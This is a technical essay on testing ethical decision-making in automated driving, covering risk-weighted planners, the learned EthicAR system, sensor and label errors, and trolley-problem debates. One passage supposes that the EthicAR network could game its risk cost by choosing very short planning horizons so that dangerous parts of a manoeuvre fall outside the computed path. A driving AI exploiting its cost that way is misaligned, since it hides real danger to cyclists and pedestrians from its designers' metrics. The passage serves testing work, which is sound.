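# Robustness of learned ethical decision-making in automated driving to sensor error and rare scenes

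## Where ethical choices enter automated driving, and what can go wrong with their inputs

In automated driving, software controls a road vehicle instead of a human driver. Any path the software takes puts someone at some risk of injury, such as the car's occupants, an oncoming driver or a cyclist near the kerb. The software therefore always distributes risk among people, often without an engineer having considered this as a moral question. Some systems weigh the possible harms explicitly, using a decision component that ranks road users or objects by harm or chooses among actions with different harms. This component works from a description of the street produced by sensors and earlier software, and that description contains mistakes. Robustness is the extent to which the component's choices stay sound when the description is wrong or the scene is rare in its training data.

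### From sensors to steering

In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) divide an automated car's software into layers. Localisation finds the car's position and heading on a digital map. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a class (car, cyclist, sign), a position, a speed and a size. Prediction, which they count as part of perception, estimates where each moving object will go next. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, braking and acceleration. Machine learning plays a large part in every layer except control, where its role is smaller.

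Automated driving software usually considers harm when it plans the car's path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes this step explicit. The planner generates many candidate paths. For each path and each road user, it estimates the collision probability and the harm (the severity of injury if they collide, on a scale from 0 to 1), then multiplies them to get the risk. It discards any path whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum, unless every path does. It then chooses the remaining path with the lowest total penalty, a sum that includes the risks to everyone and also accounts for comfort and progress. A moment later, it repeats the whole process.

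People wrote the ethical rules in that planner, although a neural network supplies its predictions. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a system in which the decision level is also learned. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial against a numerical reward or cost. The cost in this system combines collision probability with severity of harm. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) presents a planner that can minimise risk from the standpoint of any one road user or all of them together. The collective setting reduced total traffic risk the most but slightly increased the risk to the automated car.

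Not every automated car calculates harm explicitly. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that end-to-end learning, in which one network does work once split among separate modules, is becoming the predominant approach to planning. An engineer may find no harm value in such a network, but its driving will still expose some people to more danger than others.

There is also evidence that a system that ranks objects has been used on public roads. In 2024 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its whole fleet of 672 cars after one of them struck a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley during a low-speed pullover. Nobody was hurt, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists as one condition for such a crash that the perception system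 "assigned a low damage score to the object". So the software had detected an object there but given it the wrong score. That score came from the perception system, which runs before the planner, so a tester who looks for ethical choices only in the planning code could miss some.

### A cyclist and a bus

Ethical choices arise in ordinary driving, such as when a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The car can wait, pass close to the cyclist, or pass wide and come nearer to the oncoming vehicle. The cyclist is a vulnerable road user, a person without a vehicle body around them, so a contact that would only dent a car door could put them in hospital. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their risk limit with a similar scene, in which overtaking the cyclists would exceed the limit and the planner stays behind because that option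 is available. No one in the scene is about to die, but the same limit applies to every pass by every car with this software, so a slightly higher limit would mean more cyclists hit over a year.

The other case comes from *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014). An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus swings back, which is unlikely given how far it has drifted, nobody is hurt. If it doesn't, the vehicles collide at the corner, which injures people more than a full frontal crash. Whether the third option is reckless depends on how likely the bus is to swing back. The software has to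 estimate that probability from sensor readings in a fraction of a second, using logic written months or years before.

### Faults in the description of the street

A *measurement error* is a wrong position, speed or size for an object that perception did detect. If the list puts the cyclist half a metre nearer the kerb than she is, there seems to be more room to pass her than there is. On the bridge, a small error in the bus's heading could make a recovery look likely. Geisslinger's planner is exposed to such errors because it treats the present positions on its list as correct. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that collision probabilities also depend on errors in detection and localisation, but they model only the uncertainty about where other road users will go.

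A *label error* is a wrong class for a detected object, such as a pedestrian recorded as a sign. It can lead to a wrong choice even when the object's position and speed are correct, because the estimate of harm depends on the class. The same planner uses one harm model for people inside vehicles and another for people outside them, so it would apply the wrong model to a cyclist labelled as a car.

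*Missed detections* are real objects that perception does not report, and *false detections* are reported objects that do not exist. The roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) describes how Philip Koopman's team found that a commonly used vision system had trouble with people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. With a little visual noise added, the system failed to detect them through long stretches of video in which any human viewer would have seen them. This was ordinary perception software with no ethical component, but an ethical component that relied on it would calculate no collision probability or harm for a person the software missed, so that person would add nothing to the estimated risk of any path. With a false detection, the car could swerve towards a real cyclist to avoid a patch of steam that perception had reported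 as a pedestrian.

A *rare scene* is a configuration of objects and events that is absent or nearly absent from the training data, and it can occur even when the sensors are working perfectly. In the same discussion, Koopman points out that a learned system registers whether an object is statistically similar to the people in its training data, not whether it is a person. He says random samples of street footage seldom include wheelchair users, for example. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) shows that a fleet in service also meets such scenes. The company replaced its software after two incidents in what it called a rare scenario. Both happened in Phoenix on the same day in December 2023, causing minor damage and no injuries.

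*Deliberate manipulation* means changing the input to get a particular choice. In Koopman's hypothetical example, cars give extra protection to hospital staff, whom they recognise by their scrubs. Pedestrians would soon wear scrubs as a fashion, and if the cars read people's professions from their phones instead, a market in fake signals would emerge. Manipulation differs from the other faults because an attacker can search for an error that tips a close decision, whereas a random error does so only by luck.

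These faults run into one another. An unusual scene can cause a missed detection, and an attacker can try to cause a label error.

### When a changed choice is a fault

A robustness test compares the component's choices in two versions of a scene. A change of choice between them is a *decision flip*. Suppose the car waits behind the cyclist in one version and squeezes past her in the other, and the only difference is the colour of her jacket, or a few centimetres of noise in her measured position. The flip is a fault because the difference has no bearing on anyone's safety. Marilyn Wolf, another member of the roundtable, gives a technical reason to expect such flips. Modern learned systems lack a property of older control systems, in which small changes in input gave small changes in output. That property let engineers test the older systems at a few points and infer what happened in between.

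The opposite fault is a decision that stays the same when it should change. If a cyclist replaces a parked car at the edge of the lane, or the oncoming vehicle is fifty metres closer, the right choice may well change. When it does, a component that keeps the same gap and speed has failed, but a test that only counts flips in the decision would miss the failure. Koopman's yellow raincoats cause this fault directly, because if the person is missing from the list of detected objects, the car does what it would do on an empty road.

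The tester has to decide beforehand which differences between road users matter morally. European Union law settles part of this. The EU approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to *Top priority*, a commentary from a university law faculty on Comenius Blog, the regulation forbids bias by personal characteristics where a risk to life is unavoidable. If the vehicle's choice flips when a pedestrian's apparent age changes, that looks like a fault under this rule. Replacing a person in a car with a person on a bicycle could reasonably change the choice, since most proposals for ethical planners treat physical vulnerability as a reason to leave extra room.

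Suppose perception records a pedestrian as a sign, and the component steers towards the supposed sign to spare a cyclist. The component chose well given the list it received, but the choice was terrible given what was actually on the street. The remedy might be better perception, or a component that allows for doubt about its labels. A tester can only tell which if the test keeps both the true scene and the faulty list.

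Robustness to sensor error does not show that a component makes the right ethical choices. Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one that minimised the risk to its own car and ignored the risk to everyone else. They ran both through 2,000 simulated scenarios and examined the hundred highest risks for each group. The automated car was about as safe with either planner, but the selfish one exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to markedly higher risks. The planners differed less in the harm to other road users in the simulated accidents, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents. They did not test either planner under sensor error. The selfish planner could pass such a test by making the same choice however noisy the input, while still shifting risk onto the least protected road users.

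### Whether trolley cases matter for real cars

Much of the public argument about these choices has started from the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on automated cars replaced the tram with a car, and the Moral Machine, an online survey, put such dilemmas to millions of people. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, traces the trolley problem's influence on the German Ethics Commission, whose report informed Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that philosophers still disagree about whether the comparison helps.

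Critics mainly object that the chooser in a trolley case knows who is present and what each action will do to them, while a car has neither piece of information. Benjamin Kuipers argues in the roundtable that any sensor reading is compatible with a vast set of possible situations, very few of which offer only two outcomes, both fatal. The sensible action is then usually a middle course that stays as far as possible from catastrophe. It is better still to act earlier, at what he calls "upstream decision points". For example, a good driver who turns into a narrow street slows down before anyone steps out.

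Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues the same point from the mathematics. She expects automated cars to rely on a partially observable Markov decision process. The software keeps a probability for each state the world might be in, revises those probabilities with every observation, and picks the action with the best expected reward over a series of steps, so there is no single moment of choice. It would learn an answer to a trolley case only if engineers trained it on hundreds or thousands of them, and they would first have to specify the right answer. Roff would rather have people question the objectives that engineers set. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, summarises a third objection, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the collision,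 while a car too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose.

Goodall accepts the uncertainty but argues that the moral question remains. Even a faultless car will sometimes crash, for example when it is boxed in at a red light and a distracted truck driver comes up from behind. The software needs a way to weigh each possible outcome by its severity and probability, allowing for the quality of the sensor data. This is difficult both technically, because the probabilities are hard to estimate, and morally, because the severities are hard to judge. Goodall's later work urged a move from trolley problems to risk management. Drawing on that work, Geisslinger and colleagues argue that risk management has the practical advantage of covering all driving, including the case of the cyclist on the two-lane road, with the unavoidable crash treated as an extreme case.

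Keeling defends trolley cases by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which describes how real gases behave across a broad range of conditions even though no gas is ideal. A decision under risk depends on the probability and the value of each outcome, and trolley cases bear only on the value. They can show, for instance, that the amount of harm is not all that matters. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. The automated car can brake, in which case the crowd will die, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, which kills him but deflects the skid. If only total harm mattered, the car would be obliged to kill him. Keeling takes braking to be permissible and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters.

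The critics seem to be right about inputs. A trolley case stipulates who is present and what will happen to them, which are the things that sensors and predictions get wrong, so good answers to such cases are no evidence of how a component behaves under error. Keeling's argument still holds on a narrower point, which is that testers need to separate the differences that should change a choice from those that should not. A planner that counts only risk gives no weight to the difference between running the motorcyclist down and failing to save the crowd. It would make the same choice in two scenes that differed only in that respect, and judging whether that is a pass or a failure requires taking a side on the ethics.

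## Identify what the decision component computes and assumes

To test whether a wrong position or label changes the car's choice, a tester first needs to know where these inputs enter the calculation. This can vary a lot between planners. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues calculates the risk of every candidate path while the car drives. EthicAR, the learned system in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, uses nearly the same formulas during training but doesn't evaluate them while driving.

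### How a path gets its risk

The Geisslinger planner generates candidate paths using each point's distance along a reference path and its sideways offset from that path. For each future moment, its prediction network gives every other road user a most likely position with a two-dimensional bell curve around it, which is wider when the network is less certain. The planner combines this curve with the shapes of the car and the other road user to calculate a collision probability for each moment of each candidate path.

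The harm estimate comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to US crash records. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a crash caused at least a serious injury.

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

The constants c₀ and c₁ come from the crash data, c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle the impact hits, and Δv is the effective collision speed for the person whose harm the planner is estimating:

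Δv = M / (m + M) × √(v² + V² − 2vV cos α)

In this second formula, m and v are the mass and speed of that person (with their vehicle, if any), M and V are the mass and speed of the other party, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction divides it between them according to their masses, so when a car hits a cyclist, the cyclist undergoes nearly all of the change in speed.

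The researchers deliberately left out age, gender, quality of life and damage to property. A pedestrian's apparent age therefore can't alter the harm estimate, though it could affect whether perception detects the pedestrian. The formula requires a class, which determines its constants, and a mass. Cameras don't measure mass directly, so a real system would probably have to infer it from the class or the size. If it used the class, a wrong class label could make both the constants and the mass wrong.

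The planner calculates a risk for each moment but keeps only the highest one along the path, because the probabilities at successive moments aren't independent and adding them would count the same possible collision repeatedly. This shortcut is reasonable, but it ignores how long a risk lasts, so a path that exposes a cyclist to a risk of 0.01 for an instant scores the same as one that exposes her to that risk for four seconds.

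### How the planner weighs one person's risk against another's

The planner sorts candidate paths into four levels of validity, partly by checking each path against a cap called the maximum acceptable risk. If no path reaches the top level, the planner stops considering comfort and progress and minimises risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't give a value for the maximum acceptable risk, so the planner's decision to stay behind the cyclist in their example depends on a number that nobody has yet chosen for real traffic. The maximum can't be zero, since a car that accepted no risk would never move. They suggest the safety level of human drivers as a first indication, but note that the public will probably demand considerably more. They also leave the weights in the risk calculation to be settled by social agreement, and use equal weights in their own simulations.

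Four principles determine the risk part of a path's penalty. The Bayes principle is the average risk across all detected road users. The equality principle is the average difference in risk between every pair of them. The maximin principle is the worst harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least one. Since harm lies between 0 and 1, a higher power makes the number smaller, which partly makes up for ignoring probability. The responsibility principle subtracts some of the risk to people who helped create the danger.

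The equality principle can make the planner choose a path that is worse for one person and better for no one. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.02 and the car's occupant a risk of zero, while another gives both of them 0.02. With equal weights, the first path scores 0.01 for average risk plus 0.02 for inequality, and the second scores 0.02 for average risk plus zero for inequality. If worst harm, comfort and progress are the same on both paths, the planner picks the second because its total is lower. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many of them regard it as a decisive objection to equality as a goal in itself. A tester who saw the planner make this choice might suspect a sensor fault, even though the planner was working as specified.

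The planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner works out the area that each road user could physically and legally reach, and if a possible collision lies outside someone's area, it can assign responsibility to that person. The second is the danger a vehicle creates through its mass, so motorised road users always carry a small share of responsibility. The third is freedom of action, which is why the driver behind is responsible for a rear-end collision. The researchers accept that the software can't assess everything that matters, such as whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is being careless or fleeing for their life.

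The printed formula for responsibility also needs checking against the code. It subtracts r times each person's risk, where r is that person's share of responsibility, between 0 and 1. The average-risk term divides everyone's risk by the number of road users, but the printed responsibility term does not. With five road users, the net weight on the risk of a person with r = 0.3 would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. A negative weight would reward the planner for endangering that person, which the researchers say the term should never do. The equation that combines the four principles into a single risk cost also has a slip, since its last term repeats the symbol for average risk where the text describes responsibility. These may only be errors of notation, and a tester can check the public code to see which version runs.

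The published results would not reveal such a fault, because the researchers left the responsibility principle out of their evaluation. The simulated road users followed fixed behaviour and didn't react to the car, which made responsibility hard to assess. The 2,000 scenes included recordings of real traffic and scenes built by hand to be dangerous, and they covered city, country and motorway driving in the United States, Europe and China. Besides the selfish planner, the researchers ran a standard planner that ignored risk. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one for every group. Pedestrians and cyclists faced more risk than the other groups even under the ethical planner, because a collision harms them more.

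### How EthicAR learns

*Learning to Drive Ethically* trains a network using the harm formula and three of the four principles from the Geisslinger planner. At each step, the network chooses a sideways position, a speed, and a planning time of up to two seconds. Conventional software turns these into a smooth path and then into steering and acceleration. The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from earlier moments, so it can consider how a cyclist has been moving as well as where she is now.

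Two signals guide the training. The reward favours driving at the desired speed, making progress, avoiding jerky movement and arriving. The cost measures danger. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer would subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. EthicAR instead uses safe reinforcement learning, which seeks the highest reward among ways of driving whose expected total cost stays below a limit η:

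maximise J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η)

Here π is the driving policy, J is its expected reward, D is its expected cost over a whole trip (with later costs counting for less), and λ is the weight given to cost. Training raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. Dangerous moments with high costs are rare in ordinary traffic, so training replays them more often.

The limit η applies to an average over many trips, unlike the maximum acceptable risk in the Geisslinger planner, which applies to each path. A network could pass a cyclist recklessly once and still meet the limit if the rest of its driving carried little enough risk. *Learning to Drive Ethically* describes no further check that would reject a dangerous path the network proposes.

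The cost has equal weights on its three parts:

cost = 3.33 × average risk + 3.33 × average difference in risk + 3.33 × (worst harm)^γ

The published settings do not include a value for the power γ. The researchers also trained a "selfish" version whose cost is ten times the average risk to the car itself. Neither version has a responsibility term.

EthicAR calculates the collision probability in two stages. It first draws a box around the car and another around the predicted position of the other road user, and checks whether the boxes overlap. If they don't, the collision probability is zero. If they do, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance, D, which is the distance between the two positions in units of the prediction's uncertainty. The collision probability is then e^(−D²/2), the chance that a random draw from the prediction's two-dimensional bell curve would fall further from the centre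 than the car does.

In an example with invented dimensions, a car 1.8 metres wide is level with a cyclist 0.6 metres wide, and the sideways uncertainty in the cyclist's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If their centres are 1.1 metres apart, the boxes overlap by ten centimetres, D is 2.2 and the collision probability is about 0.089. If their centres are 1.3 metres apart, there is a ten-centimetre gap between the boxes and the formulas give a collision probability of zero, although no driver would call that pass safe. The bell curve is meant to account for uncertainty in the cyclist's position, but it affects the result only when the predicted boxes already touch. A small measurement error can therefore determine whether the formulas give any risk at all.

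In the same example, suppose the car weighs 1,500 kilograms and travels at 15 metres per second, while the cyclist and her bicycle weigh 90 kilograms and travel at 5 metres per second in the same direction. Her Δv is 9.4 metres per second and the car's is 0.6. The published settings are c₀ = 4.457, c₁ = 0.177 and, for a side impact, c₂ = 0.244. If speeds are in metres per second, as elsewhere in the paper, her harm is 0.073 and the harm to the car's occupants is 0.016. If the boxes overlap, her risk is 0.089 × 0.073, or about 0.0065.

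The settings list only one pair of c₀ and c₁, though Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate constants for people outside vehicles. If EthicAR's code uses this one pair for everyone, the cyclist's greater harm comes entirely from her lower mass, and the formula does not account for her having no vehicle body around her.

### What the network sees when it drives

All of these calculations are done in training and evaluation. During driving, the network receives a list of numbers and returns a position, a speed and a planning time. It doesn't receive the predicted movements of other vehicles that were used to compute the training cost. *Learning to Drive Ethically* argues that the network learns to anticipate those movements from the positions and speeds it does receive. Even if it does, a tester has no harm value or collision probability to inspect when EthicAR's choice looks wrong, and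 has to change the input and watch what the car does. In the Geisslinger planner, a tester can read the risk assigned to each person on each path.

The list of numbers covers the car's own motion, the edges of the road, the next two points on the route and the other road users. Each other road user has four numbers, for distance and relative speed along the road and across it. None of them gives its mass, size or heading. The cost function used in training depends on mass, so hitting a lorry has a different cost from hitting a small car, but the network receives the same numbers for both if they have the same position and velocity.

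A road user's class affects the decision only by determining their place in the list. Vehicles have one set of places, and pedestrians and cyclists share another. If perception records a cyclist as a pedestrian, the network receives the same numbers and makes the same choice. If it records the cyclist as a car, the numbers move to the vehicle places, which the network has learned to treat differently. If it records the cyclist as a sign, the cyclist is left out of the list, just as in a missed detection, because the list has no places for signs, debris or utility poles.

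The network chooses its own planning time, and the risk of a path is the highest risk within that time. The network could therefore lower the computed risk by planning only a fraction of a second ahead, so that the path ends before the dangerous part of a manoeuvre begins. This may never happen, because the reward adds up over the same period and so encourages longer plans. A tester can check by recording the planning times the network chooses as the vehicle approaches a cyclist or a crossing.

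### What the results measure

The researchers trained EthicAR in the MetaDrive simulator on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's public traffic recordings, then tested it on 75 scenes they had held back. They compared it with versions that lacked one of its features. They also trained a "standard" network on the reward alone, with no cost for risk. The table shows the mean estimated risk to other road users at a cost limit of 0.6, the strictest of the three they tried.

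| System | Cost counts only the car's own risk | Cost counts everyone's risk |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| EthicAR without replay of dangerous moments | 0.154 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR without memory of earlier moments | 0.158 | 0.213 |
| Network with the cost subtracted from the reward, no limit | 0.164 | 0.158 |

The standard network scored 0.398, the selfish version of EthicAR scored 0.099, and the ethical version scored 0.071. Over nine-tenths of the fall from 0.398 to 0.071 therefore occurred without giving any weight to people outside the car. The researchers explain that a car which avoids collisions for its own sake also drives more smoothly around others. The standard network also differs from EthicAR in its training method, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of counting risk.

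Ethics might explain only the difference between 0.099 and 0.071. The reported spreads around these means are 0.070 and 0.074. If they are standard deviations across the 75 scenes, the difference is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but hardly conclusive. In two of the other three rows, counting everyone's risk slightly increased the risk to others. The researchers take this as a sign that those versions had learned poorly from the cost. *Learning to Drive Ethically* also reports that a stricter limit reduced risk to others in both versions of EthicAR. As the limit tightened, this risk fell from 0.099 to 0.088 to 0.071 in the ethical version, but in the selfish version it rose from 0.119 to 0.157 and then fell to 0.099.

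In one scene, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard network steers sideways until its path no longer meets the cyclist's, then overtakes through a very narrow gap. EthicAR stays behind the cyclist, and its highest risk to others remains at about 0.1. In another scene, a vehicle turns onto the main road in front of the car. EthicAR slows down although it has right of way, while the standard network and the version without replay both collide with the vehicle.

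The researchers were struck by EthicAR's caution around the cyclist, because their cost function treats all road users alike. Their reward function, however, deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. All the networks had this reward function, and the standard one still squeezed past the cyclist, so the larger penalty can't fully explain EthicAR's caution. But the difference in penalties is an ethical weighting, and a tester who read only the code labelled as ethical would miss it.

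A larger problem is that the test scored the networks with the same risk formulas used to train them. If a car passes ten centimetres from a cyclist and the formula gave that pass a collision probability of zero in training, it gets zero in the results too. The researchers partly address this by also recording the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. They looked for moments when it fell below two seconds while the risk to others was above 0.25, and found only three isolated cases for the ethical version of EthicAR. This check still uses their risk estimate for one of its two conditions. Simpler measures, such as the gap to the cyclist and the speed of the pass, would not depend on that estimate.

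Li and Okhrin (2025) revised the study in November 2025 and retitled it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. The abstract now describes closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated world responds to the car. Across two sets of interactive scenes and five training runs with different random starting points, it reports 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts at matched levels of task success, with comfort within 5 per cent. In traffic research, a conflict usually means a near miss. Counting near misses is a better test than average estimated risk, and repeating the training makes it less likely that the result came from one lucky run. The abstract mentions no test with sensor noise, mislabelled objects or missed detections.

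### What EthicAR takes for granted

*Learning to Drive Ethically* explicitly assumes a reliable perception module that supplies accurate information in real time. This is a sensible way to study decisions separately from perception, but it means that every position and speed in the 75 test scenes was correct. The results therefore can't show whether EthicAR would still wait behind the cyclist if her measured position suddenly jumped by half a metre. Because the network has only seen clean data, its memory of earlier moments could plausibly either smooth out the jump or carry the error forward after the sensors had recovered.

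Another assumption concerns how pedestrians and cyclists will move. A neural network predicts the movement of vehicles, as in the Geisslinger planner, but for pedestrians and cyclists the training cost uses the path they took in the recording, with random noise from a bell curve added. This noise goes into the cost and not into the numbers that the network receives, so it does not test the network's robustness to noise. It would also be unsuitable for such a test because it leaves the estimated path right on average, whereas real predictions can be wrong in a consistent direction, for instance when software expects a pedestrian to wait at the kerb and she steps out.

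The same assumption affects the results, because the researchers estimated risk in the test with the formulas from training. The figure of 0.071 therefore relies on knowledge of where pedestrians and cyclists, the people the system is meant to protect, were about to go. No car on a real street has that knowledge. The researchers say the next step is to add predictions for pedestrians and cyclists.

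The list of road users also has a fixed length, with room for the eight nearest vehicles and for four pedestrians or cyclists. This is enough for many recorded streets, so testing on them doesn't show what happens when the limit is exceeded. Outside a school, a fifth child would be left off the list, and the network would choose as if that child weren't there, even with perfect sensors. If the places go to the nearest people, as they do for vehicles, the child left out could be the one running towards the road from further away. False detections can also push real people off the list, for example when perception reports a patch of steam as a pedestrian.

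A tester can check this limit without a model of sensor error by running one scene twice. The scene has four people on the pavement and a fifth about to cross, and one of the four is removed for the second run. If the car brakes only in the second run, the limit caused the failure to brake in the first. The Geisslinger planner averages over every detected road user and has no stated limit of this kind, but it depends just as heavily on the list of detected users being correct.

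### Whether protecting others costs the car's occupants

These planners differ in whether protecting other road users puts the car at greater risk. Geisslinger and colleagues found that their ethical planner moved some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, but reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it increased the risk to the car. The collective setting in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* also left the car slightly worse off. EthicAR appears to avoid this trade-off at the strictest cost limit, where the risk to the car was 0.029 in the ethical version and 0.041 in the selfish one. At the loosest limit the order reversed, with 0.031 for the ethical version and 0.025 for the selfish one.

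Differences this small could come from training as easily as from the ethical goal. A planner that calculates risk directly finds the lowest-risk path among its candidates, so when it stops minimising the car's own risk, that risk is likely to rise a little. A learned network isn't guaranteed to find the lowest-risk path. The selfish version of EthicAR may have learned its goal badly, in which case the ethical version outperformed a weak baseline. Neither version is therefore a safe reference point for robustness testing. If sensor noise brings the ethical version's choices closer to the selfish version's, the tester still has to check who is at risk and by how much.

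### What to write down before testing

A tester can record most of what matters about a decision component on one page, using the code where possible and the published description otherwise.

- Inputs: every number the component receives while driving, with its unit and its source, and how many road users fit in the list. Note which quantities appear only in training.
- Labels used: every place where an object's class changes a constant, a position in the list or a penalty, including the ordinary driving reward. Note what happens to an object whose class has no place.
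- Caps: whether a limit on risk applies to each path, to each person or to an average over many trips, and what value it has.
- Training data: which scenes the component learned from, how often pedestrians and cyclists came close to the car in them, and whether the positions were ever wrong. For a harm formula, note which country's crashes it came from and whether they included people outside vehicles.
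- Fallback: what the car does when no path is acceptable, or when the list is suddenly empty. The Geisslinger planner switches to minimising risk alone. *Learning to Drive Ethically* describes no fallback for EthicAR, so the tester would have to ask the developers or provoke the situation in simulation.

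## Calculate which input errors would change the choice

A tester who has a decision component's formulas can calculate which input errors would change its choice before anyone runs a simulation. The calculations below apply published formulas to invented scenes, so they show how an error affects a formula's result, but not how often sensors make that error.

### The reversal margin

Suppose a car has two paths. Path A brings it near a cyclist, with a collision probability of 0.30 and a harm of 0.20, so the risk is 0.06. Path B brings it near a pedestrian, with a collision probability of 0.10 and a harm of 0.50, so the risk is 0.05. A component that only minimises risk takes path B. If it overestimates path B's collision probability by more than 20 per cent, to above 0.12, the estimated risk rises above 0.06 and the component takes path A.

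That 20 per cent is the *reversal margin*, the smallest error in an input that changes the choice. Risk is the product of collision probability and harm, so the margin is the same for both. A tester can find it by dividing the larger risk by the smaller and subtracting one. Errors on path A work in the opposite direction, so underestimating either of its inputs by more than a sixth also changes the choice.

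Several small errors can together change the choice. Overestimating path B by 10 per cent and underestimating path A by 9 per cent is enough. If all four numbers are wrong in the direction that favours path A, errors of 5 per cent each are enough. An error that affects both paths equally cancels out, so path B still ranks first if the harm formula overstates every injury by 30 per cent.

Shared errors do not cancel out when the component compares risk with a fixed limit, as the Geisslinger planner does. Suppose the maximum acceptable risk is 0.055 and overtaking a cyclist carries a risk of 0.06. A planner that underestimates every risk by 10 per cent estimates this risk at 0.054 and allows the car to overtake. Geisslinger and colleagues say that such a limit leads to better decisions, assuming the car assesses risk reliably.

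False detections can also push a path over the limit. When the planner checks the car's own risk, it combines the risks from collisions with different road users as 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…, so every extra object raises the total. Five road users who each pose a risk of 0.01 to the car give a total of 0.049. A falsely detected sixth with the same risk raises it to 0.059, so the planner would discard the path if the limit were 0.05.

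A false detection can make the same planner less cautious too, because the Bayes principle divides the summed risk by the number of detected road users. Suppose overtaking puts a risk of 0.06 on a cyclist and none on the car's occupant, and the time it saves lowers the planner's penalty by 0.025. The average risk is 0.03, so the planner stays behind. If the perception system then reports a third person on the far pavement, at no risk, the average drops to 0.02 and the planner overtakes, whether or not that person is real. The equality term also shrinks by a third in this scene. The researchers divided by the number of road users so that busy scenes wouldn't inflate the penalty, but this also makes the risk to one cyclist count for less on a crowded street.

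The tester has to calculate the margin on the whole penalty, because a term other than risk may decide the choice. Suppose the Geisslinger planner faces paths A and B, each path endangers only one of the two people, and the average risk, the inequality and the worst harm have equal weights. Leaving out the car's occupants, path A scores 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.29 and path B scores 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.575. The planner chooses path A by a wide margin because the maximin principle doesn't account for how unlikely the worse injury is. The power applied to the worst harm would have to exceed about six before the planner chose path B. Neither of the two papers that use this principle gives the value of that power, so a tester has to find it in the code before calculating any margin.

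A small margin also isn't necessarily dangerous. If an error makes the risk-minimising component choose path A, the true risk rises only from 0.05 to 0.06. When a component compares two risks directly, the added risk from a wrong choice cannot exceed the error in the estimated difference between them. Close decisions therefore flip easily, but the wrong choice usually adds little risk. The cases to look for are those where a small error in a position or label causes a large error in the estimated risk.

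### A person recorded as a parked car

A wrong label can cause such a large error because an object's class affects both the mass and the constants used in the harm estimate. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), the collision-speed formula that both planners use gives the pedestrian's change in speed as 1,500 / 1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 metres per second. If the perception system labels her as a parked car of 1,500 kilograms, the formula gives 1,500 / 3,000 × 10, or 5 metres per second.

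The tester needs the constants for each class to convert the change in speed into harm. Geisslinger and colleagues didn't print their separate constants for people inside and outside vehicles, so the table uses the single set from *Learning to Drive Ethically* for everyone, with speeds in metres per second. The table sets the impact constant to zero for a frontal collision because that paper lists values only for side and rear impacts.

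| | Recorded as a pedestrian | Recorded as a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed change, struck person or car | 9.5 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
| Harm, struck person or car | 0.059 | 0.027 |
| Speed change, occupants of the automated car | 0.5 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
| Harm, occupants of the automated car | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| Sum of the two harms | 0.071 | 0.055 |

The estimated harm to the pedestrian falls by more than half, so a component that considered only her would accept about 2.2 times the collision probability it should. But the label error also raises the estimated harm to the car's occupants, because the formula now treats the collision as one with a heavy object. The total estimated harm falls by 23 per cent, which is still enough to reverse a choice as close as the one between paths A and B. A selfish planner would steer further away from the pedestrian than it would with the correct label, but only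 because of a predicted injury to the occupants that would never happen.

The formula also gives a harm of 0.011 when the change in speed is zero, so the change in speed accounts for only about 0.001 of the occupants' 0.012 in the pedestrian column.

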